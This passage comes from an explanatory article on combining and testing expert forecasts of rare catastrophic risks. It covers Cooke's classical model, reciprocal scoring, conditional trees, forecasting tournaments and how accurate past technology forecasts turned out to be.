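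These gains are real but modest, and hindsight inflates two of them. Sevilla chose the exponent of 1.5 because it fitted these questions, and the 36% figure was known only after the questions had resolved. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a theoretical exponent that can be chosen in advance and approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows. It gives the best worst-case performance under certain assumptions, including that each additional forecaster contributes less new information than the last. Neyman cautioned that the exponent should ultimately come from data.

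No such data exist for an unprecedented risk, and people disagree about the base rate that the forecast should move away from. Experts also tend to rely on the same small literature, so much of their information is shared. Neyman suspected that forecasts close together need less extremising because the forecasters probably know the same things. But people who have read the same papers can disagree about how much weight to give the same arguments, so five widely scattered answers do not necessarily need more extremising.

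People tend to overstate tiny probabilities when asked about them, which is one argument for pushing the estimates down. But there is no particular reason to expect an exponent that suits everyday questions to correct this bias by the right amount. Experience would not soon reveal a mistake either, because a rule that pushes every small risk towards zero looks slightly better each year until a catastrophe happens.

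### Cooke's classical model

The rules above can give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by their results on calibration questions. It is called the *classical model* because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, foodborne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

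In the Classical Model, experts estimate quantities, such as the number of infections in a year. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. Experts answer the questions the organisers care about and, usually, about ten calibration questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how the analyst turns the answers into weights.

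The analyst first measures *statistical accuracy*. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If s₁ to s₄ are the proportions that actually fall in each interval, p₁ to p₄ are the expected proportions and M is the number of calibration questions, the analyst calculates:

R = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

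R is zero when the proportions match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The statistical accuracy score is a *p-value*, the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would get a mismatch at least this large by luck. The analyst reads it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

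The second measure, the *information* score, rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes the smallest interval that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, if it is known, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this extended interval that an expert's four intervals take up, the score for one question is:

I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

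On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1. The analyst averages each expert's scores across the questions. When the answers span several orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the intervals on a logarithmic scale.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. Here are three invented experts who each answered ten calibration questions, with a cut-off of 0.05. For each expert, the true values outside the ranges are split equally above and below them, and those inside are split equally on either side of the medians.

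| Expert | True values outside the 5th–95th percentile range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 81% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 19% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but gets no weight, because statistical accuracy can vary by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information usually varies by a factor of less than three. This design makes it very hard for experts to offset overconfidence by giving narrow ranges.

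The theory requires a cut-off but does not specify its value. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that some analysts use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, and others set it low enough to include every expert. A third option is to choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Even with a panel of 20, the forecast may then depend almost entirely on two people, although the others still affect the width of the extended interval and the study reports their reasoning.

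### Averaging distributions or averaging percentiles

Once the weights are set, the classical model averages the experts' whole probability distributions. Many analysts average the percentiles instead, which is easier but can give a very different result. Suppose one expert's 5th and 95th percentiles are 0 and 1, and another's are 10 and 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6. This is as narrow as each expert's own range, but both experts consider it very unlikely to contain the answer. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities and gives a range of roughly 0 to 11.

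Cooke has strongly opposed averaging percentiles, while Lichtendahl and two colleagues recommended it in 2013. The test data support Cooke's position. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that equally weighted percentile averages failed a test of statistical accuracy at the conventional 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

The choice of how to combine judgements affects best guesses as well as ranges. In an elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found that,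 across 570 such predictions, averaging medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from using performance weights.

### Does performance weighting work?

The 33 studies in the 2017 analysis were professional projects carried out between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions each. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. This supports the case for testing experts, but it does not show that a weighted combination of their judgements will do better on new questions.

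Performance weighting had a higher combined score (statistical accuracy multiplied by information) than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, and the score was typically more than three times as high. But the analysts used the same calibration questions to set and test the weights, which favours performance weighting.

A fairer test is *cross-validation*, in which analysts set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies. Such a lopsided result would have a 0.1% chance of occurring if the two methods were equally good. Performance weighting's typical advantage was about 1.4-fold, down from more than threefold without cross-validation.

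Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies, 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, and performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42 of the studies. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. On questions that had not been used to set the weights, the average statistical accuracy score was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. Performance weighting still did better overall because its distributions were much narrower, and therefore more informative. For many engineering decisions, the narrower distributions are worth the loss of accuracy, but someone mainly worried about failing to anticipate a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider, slightly more accurate ranges from equal weighting.

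The same paper tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. For each study, a computer shuffled the answers to every question among the panel members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with no consistent skill. If the real differences had been luck, the panel's average accuracy would have exceeded 95% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one set of questions.

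Reweighting a panel does not help much when all its experts perform poorly. By 2022, Cooke had data from 58 studies with 615 experts. In one study, labelled "Spain", all five experts performed very poorly, and their combined statistical accuracy was below 0.0001 under either weighting.

### Clemen's critique

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, asked whether the method gives experts an incentive to state their honest beliefs on every question, and whether performance weighting still beats equal weighting on questions not used to set the weights. To test the second, Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

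In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the remaining data favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted forecast gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error, because each removal shifts weight towards the expert who gave the removed result the lower probability.

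Cooke instead took the 13 usable studies with at least 16 questions, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of these 26 comparisons. In a much larger exercise, which Cooke (2013) reviewed in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues found that it did better in 45 of 62 studies.

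Cooke's answer on honesty was that experts score best in the long run, over a whole set of questions, by stating their true beliefs. Scoring each question separately can favour a badly calibrated forecaster. Suppose two forecasters each give probabilities of rain from 5% to 95% over 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke regards this as a serious fault in such scores. Others might well prefer the second forecaster, who separates wet days from dry ones perfectly and only needs to be more confident.

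Clemen's question about new data has a fairly convincing answer, but Cooke or close colleagues carried out much of the validation, and the main measure of success is the score that the model itself uses to set weights. An independent measure gave a similar result. In the Eggstaff exercise, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, though these came from repeatedly splitting the same 62 studies.

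Ten calibration questions are also too few to rank experts reliably. Cooke compared a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert has a 14% chance of getting the higher accuracy score on ten questions and a 24% chance on five.

### Shared errors

Adding experts to a panel improves the average only to the extent that their errors differ. If each of n experts has an error with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the variance of their average is:

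Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. Otherwise it never falls below ρσ². Suppose each expert's estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the organisers average the logarithms of the estimates. The typical error of the panel would then be:

| Number of experts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
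|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 5 | 2.8-fold | 6.0-fold |
| 25 | 1.6-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 100 | 1.3-fold | 5.1-fold |

If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is less accurate than two experts whose errors are independent. Adding 75 people to a panel of 25 would barely improve its accuracy, but adding a few who rely on different evidence might.

The correlation is hard to measure for an unprecedented risk. Cooke and colleagues report that studies of older classical-model data by Kevin Wilson and Malcolm Farrow found very few experts with strongly correlated errors across questions. Those panels answered many questions whose true answers became known. A panel on engineered pandemics may answer just one question that matters. If all the experts make the same mistaken assumption about it, their answers will agree closely, and no aggregation rule can detect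 the mistake from the answers alone.

### Can an unprecedented risk have calibration questions?

The best calibration questions are about the same field as the main question and require predictions that can be checked soon after the elicitation. Hanea and Nane consider predictions in a neighbouring field, or existing but unpublished data from the same field, reasonable substitutes. Existing data from a neighbouring field are a last resort. In one project, experts judged how a parasite would affect a species of oyster in which nobody had studied it. The analysts tested them with questions about the same parasite in a different oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

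Organisers could do something similar for a pandemic or an AI accident by asking how many laboratory infections next year's safety reports will list, or how often a new AI system will break a particular rule in testing. The answers would show which experts give ranges that are much too narrow, but not whether skill on such questions carries over to unprecedented risks, which Beard and colleagues doubt. Hanea and Nane say that researchers do not yet know how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects. They also cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

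The weights can be unstable even with good questions. A 2018 study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out.

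The classical model is also hard to apply because it tests ranges for quantities, while the main question about an unprecedented risk is often the probability of a single event. Hanea and Nane note that a version for such probabilities exists but has rarely been used, and that it needs many more calibration questions. The number becomes impractical for tiny probabilities. If an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts look accurate, but there would be a 5% chance of the same result even if every true probability were 1%.

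## How can a forecast be tested when the answer comes decades later?

Even fifty years of waiting would do little to settle a disagreement about a rare event. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the two medians from the 2025 survey. The chance of fifty years without such an epidemic is:

0.997⁵⁰ ≈ 86% if the yearly risk is 0.3%

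0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 47% if the yearly risk is 1.5%

Fifty years without the event therefore favours the lower figure by only about 1.8 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally plausible would then be 65% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 250 years without the event.

Forecasters also have little reason to work hard when the answer is decades away. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an adviser who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt and is paid for accuracy only if the firm survives. The adviser's best strategy is to say zero. Experts on global catastrophes face the same incentive, because they don't expect to be paid after one. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to reward and check long-range forecasts.

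### Reciprocal scoring

One option is *reciprocal scoring*. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay within days, even if the question is about 2100.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, forecasters rewarded for matching each other will naturally settle on the most accurate answer if they expect everyone else to aim for accuracy. But they could also settle on a less accurate one. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful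 modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize.

Careful work is the only stable choice for forecasters if they all know that at least one of them will always do it and all believe that it leads to the same answer. The second condition is hard to meet for an unprecedented risk. Experts on AI or engineered pandemics can study a question for years and still disagree by a factor of a hundred.

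Karger and colleagues also describe a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. If t is the forecaster's own best estimate, m is the average they expect from the others, and α and π are the importance of truth and of the prize, the best forecast to submit is:

f = (α × t + π × m) / (α + π)

In the model, everyone's evidence is centred on the truth, so a forecaster's own estimate (t) equals the answer they expect from others (m), and honesty is the best strategy. If a forecaster instead believes a risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, the formula gives a best answer of (10 + 3 × 1)/4, or 3.25%. A larger prize would encourage more research, but it would also pull this forecaster's answer closer to 1%.

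### Does predicting other people produce accurate forecasts?

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with questions about oil prices, COVID-19 cases, the temperature in New York and other outcomes that would be known at the end of the month. They recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes by predicting the actual outcomes, another by predicting the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third was entered in a random prize draw.

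On a standardised error scale, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the group judged against outcomes, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the group in the draw. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did significantly better than the third. On a second measure, which covered the forecasters' ranges as well as their central estimates, the group judged against outcomes had a slight advantage.

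This is good evidence that people make an effort when asked to predict a skilled panel's forecast. It is weaker evidence for the full method, because the participants probably considered the panel much better forecasters than themselves. As Lehmann points out, that gave them a stronger reason to look for the truth than they would have had when predicting equals. The questions also had plenty of recent data behind them, which questions about human extinction lack.

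A second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with no sudden policy change and under 13 policies or policy combinations, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83. They expected the most effective option, a mask mandate combined with mass distribution of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, to save more than 40,000 lives that year.

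Nobody can rerun 2020 to check the policy estimates, but the baseline forecasts can be compared with reported deaths. The forecasters' combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two teams can therefore rank policies in much the same order even when the underlying forecasts are badly wrong.

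### Does it reward guessing the consensus?

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for reporting what they think others believe. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game in which players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the others probably don't know the species. Similarly, a biologist who knows of an unreported laboratory accident has a reason to leave it out of a forecast if the other team is unlikely to have heard about it.

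Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But their COVID-19 teams started with a dozen people each, and for a team of that size the chance is 28%. Large teams also don't help someone who has the same facts as everyone else but interprets them differently, which is often the case with unprecedented risks.

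In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated the average difference at about 15%. That is small, but these forecasters mostly approached the question in similar ways. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is a hundred times more likely than their colleagues do has a stronger temptation to misreport their belief.

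Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honest answers when the correct answer is unknown and concluded that there is still too little evidence to recommend them for science, policy or business. Many are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay. One encouraging result in the review comes from Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, who found that scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved their estimates of low-probability events about as much as scoring them against the outcomes.

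Comparing forecasters with each other can also help organisers decide whom to trust. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used such comparisons to estimate the skill of forecasters who had no track record, and gave the better ones more weight. This improved the accuracy of the combined forecasts across 14 sets of human predictions.

### Short-range questions as stand-ins

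Another approach replaces the distant question with several that resolve soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend choosing early indicators that are closely related to the long-range outcome but not to each other. Five measures of AI progress that always rise together provide little more information than one.

Such indicators give early warning and can also serve as calibration questions, though Beard and colleagues doubt that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to distant questions.

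The 2022 proposal would give forecasters some immediate feedback by pairing every distant question with a reciprocal one, which asks them to predict other people's forecasts. According to the proposal, these predictions would probably lose accuracy more slowly over long periods than predictions of events, although nobody knew how fast the accuracy of either would decline. The proposal also warned that agreement between teams might come from a shared misconception. Somebody still has to decide which early events matter, and a poor choice may go unnoticed for decades.

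### Conditional trees

A *conditional tree* makes that choice more systematic. It starts with a distant outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI, and branches according to whether certain earlier events happen. Forecasters estimate the chance of each event and the chance of the final outcome on each branch. If the final estimate is the same whether or not an event happens, asking about that event does not help predict the outcome. For example, whether the Red Sox win the World Series should not change anyone's estimate of the risk from AI.

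A useful event must be reasonably likely as well as alarming. Suppose a forecaster puts some long-range risk at 2%. Event A has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 11%, while its absence would lower the estimate to 1%. The average change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points. Event B would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, so its average change is about 0.1 points. By this simple measure, a question about event A is almost 20 times as informative as one about event B.

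McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) tried the method on AI between May 2022 and October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (defined as the world's population falling below 5,000). The interviewees then named events they considered at least 10% likely that would significantly change their estimate.

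The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions with precise resolution rules. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Eight skilled forecasters estimated the probability of each event and how a yes or a no would change their estimate of the probability of extinction. From these figures, the researchers calculated each question's *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change their belief, and expressed it as a percentage of the maximum possible.

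Of the 13 new questions tested, nine scored higher than all 10 comparison questions, which were among the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but with so few questions and forecasters that difference was not statistically significant.

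| Question | Source | Average value of information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems seriously restrict people's lives in some country? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will an effort to align superhuman AI succeed? | Platform | 0.28% |
| Will AI pass a well-known long-running Turing test bet? | Platform | 0.27% |

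The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because platform users don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. The scores also measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, and people may not react to an event as they predicted. The researchers plan to check this when the first questions resolve in 2030. Even the best question scored only about 6% of the maximum, so its answer would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

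The interviews still produced questions on subjects that the platforms had neglected. Questions about harm caused by AI made up 20% of the new set and 7% of the platform set. The forecasters, who were relatively sceptical of AI risk, learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts, who were very concerned about it, put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers could make AI systems follow human intentions. This difference makes it hard to choose one set of early warnings that both groups would accept, although the groups were too small to show how general it is.

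### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute combined several of these ideas in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other subjects, with deadlines ranging from a couple of years away to the end of the century. Bridget Williams, in an account written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but another post by the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

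The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, either experts or superforecasters. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth they could revise their forecasts after reading another team's reasoning. This order let the organisers record what each group thought before it met the other.

Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, for predicting other participants' views and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The condition about accuracy matters, because a prize for persuasion alone would reward good rhetoric. The 2022 proposal suggested measuring a persuasive explanation by the improvement in its readers' Brier scores:

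Improvement = (p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

Here p is the reader's original forecast, Δ is the change after reading, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an explanation moves a reader from 30% to 50% and the event happens, the writer scores 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. If it doesn't happen, the writer scores −0.16. For a question about 2100, this score still can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

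In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which fits this explanation.

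The format may have contributed. In comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for replies. Another wanted live conversations instead of comment threads. A reader of the paper noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which meant that many people were not there to be persuaded by the end.

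The institute also found that participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophe. This is evidence for the lower estimates only if people who predict others' views well also predict the distant future well, which nobody has shown. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so some participants may have predicted better simply because their own views were typical. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

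The tournament's short-range questions are a more direct test. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, so the institute could compare participants' early accuracy with their long-range estimates. Later results will show whether the people who did well on the first questions continue to do so.

### When a forecast about opinions looks like a forecast about the world

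The institute's next large project shows how easily these substitutes can cause confusion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and other fields. The institute puts the same kinds of questions to superforecasters and the public, and writes most of the questions so that it can later check who was right.

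One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. People might still disagree in 2030 about which description fits best, so the institute planned to let the panel decide. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, and their average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The first version of the report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

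Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed an error in the LEAP survey report. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains that the report mixed up how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert gives "rapid" a 90% chance of being the most common choice and expects 85% of members to choose it. If progress isn't rapid, both figures are 20%.

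| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | The expert's own belief | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% | 35% |

LEAP asked the third question, but a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the answer as if it were to the first. The answers can differ greatly. An expert with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23% to LEAP's actual question would personally give rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

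The best answer to LEAP's question depends on the scoring rule. The penalty was the squared error, so the best answer was 35%, an average of the two possible results. If the penalty had been the absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share expected in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey whose scenario descriptions alone ran to more than three pages. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody knows how many of the answers behind the 23% were really probabilities of rapid progress.

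The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that a prediction about the panel can be scored, unlike a personal opinion about "rapid progress". It also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the whole report, but recommended asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario and then asking separately what they expect the panel to say.

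## How accurate were past expert forecasts of new technology?

Researchers can now check a 1964 forecast about the year 2000 directly against what happened. They have graded several large sets of old technology forecasts and report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from how they chose and graded the forecasts. The rates exclude developments that forecasters never thought to mention.

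### RAND's forecasts for 1984 and 2000

In 1963 and 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used the Delphi method to look 10 to 50 years ahead (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). Their six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one of the four questionnaires. Just over half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

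For most developments, the panels estimated the year by which each had a 50% chance of happening. Their members disagreed more about distant events. If the median date was x years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from 2x/3 to 5x/3 years away. For an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years ahead, that range was 1988 to 2024.

| Development | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
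| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | Achieved in 1969 |
| Birth control by pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 | The pill was on sale in the US from 1960 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No power plant yet |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Vaccines still target particular diseases |
| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | 6.1 billion |

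The population panel's error grew with time. Bauman (2020) points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

Gordon later counted organ transplants, artificial organs, central databanks and automatic translation among the panels' successes, and fusion, weather control and a landing on Mars among their failures. He gave little weight to whether the predicted dates were right. For example, the panels expected translating machines by 1984, long before translation software was good enough for everyday use.

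*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used a stricter test. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within a set margin of the predicted date, equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A 1964 forecast for 1984 had a margin of six years either way. Of the 61 RAND forecasts that Mullins could check, 11 (18%) succeeded, although Mullins's table gives 16.4%.

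Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time. With a few outliers removed, forecasts by expert panels, nearly all of them from the RAND study, succeeded 17% of the time, a difference small enough to be luck. Mullins nevertheless concluded that every method, including expert panels, was more accurate than guessing. The statistical test doesn't support this, because it only checked whether methods were significantly worse than guessing.

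### Other old forecasts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) had already applied the 30% rule to about 300 technology forecasts. Of those looking up to 10 years ahead, 38% to 39% succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. Mullins, who worked on both studies, found no such decline in 435 forecasts from 16 documents, which also covered subjects such as population and the economy. The success rate was 34% at 10 years and 36% beyond 20. The rule's margin grows with the length of the forecast, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one, and this may hide some loss of accuracy.

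Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% had an average rating good enough to count as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

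Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener seem to have been badly overconfident. Besides their main list of forecasts, they published a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities from 17% to 83%, so the innovations on the main list should have been more than 83% likely, but fewer than half of them happened within the forecast period.

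Military forecasts did much better in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources, mostly from the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76.

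Kott and Perconti compare this with a 1981 study of mental health care that predicted nine developments would happen within 30 years and nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

An older review, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. Experts in the specific technology were no more accurate than others. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is discouraging for anyone estimating risks, because risks are effects.

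| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Varied | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967 | 33 | Good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Up to 10 | Right date, within the 30% margin | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Longer-range forecasts from the same set | 11 or more | Right date, within the 30% margin | 14% |
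| Mullins | 435 on various subjects | 10 or more | Right date, within the 30% margin | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Computers, trends and dates

Forecasts about computing were unusually accurate. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but fewer than about half of those in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's study, the average grade was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protective equipment.

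Albright suggests that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful, and only had to extend the trend. Mullins's results fit this explanation, since forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time. An unprecedented catastrophe has no trend to extrapolate, but there may be one for the capabilities that could cause it.

Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate overall, but expert methods produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, on time or not.

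Mullins's data do not show this pattern. Eventually, 19 of the 58 expert forecasts came true, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts based on numerical trends. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 panels, which were asked about gravity control and talking to extraterrestrials as well as weather forecasts. The experts' lower success rate may be due more to the difficulty of RAND's questions than to any weakness of experts.

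### Why the success rates cannot be compared

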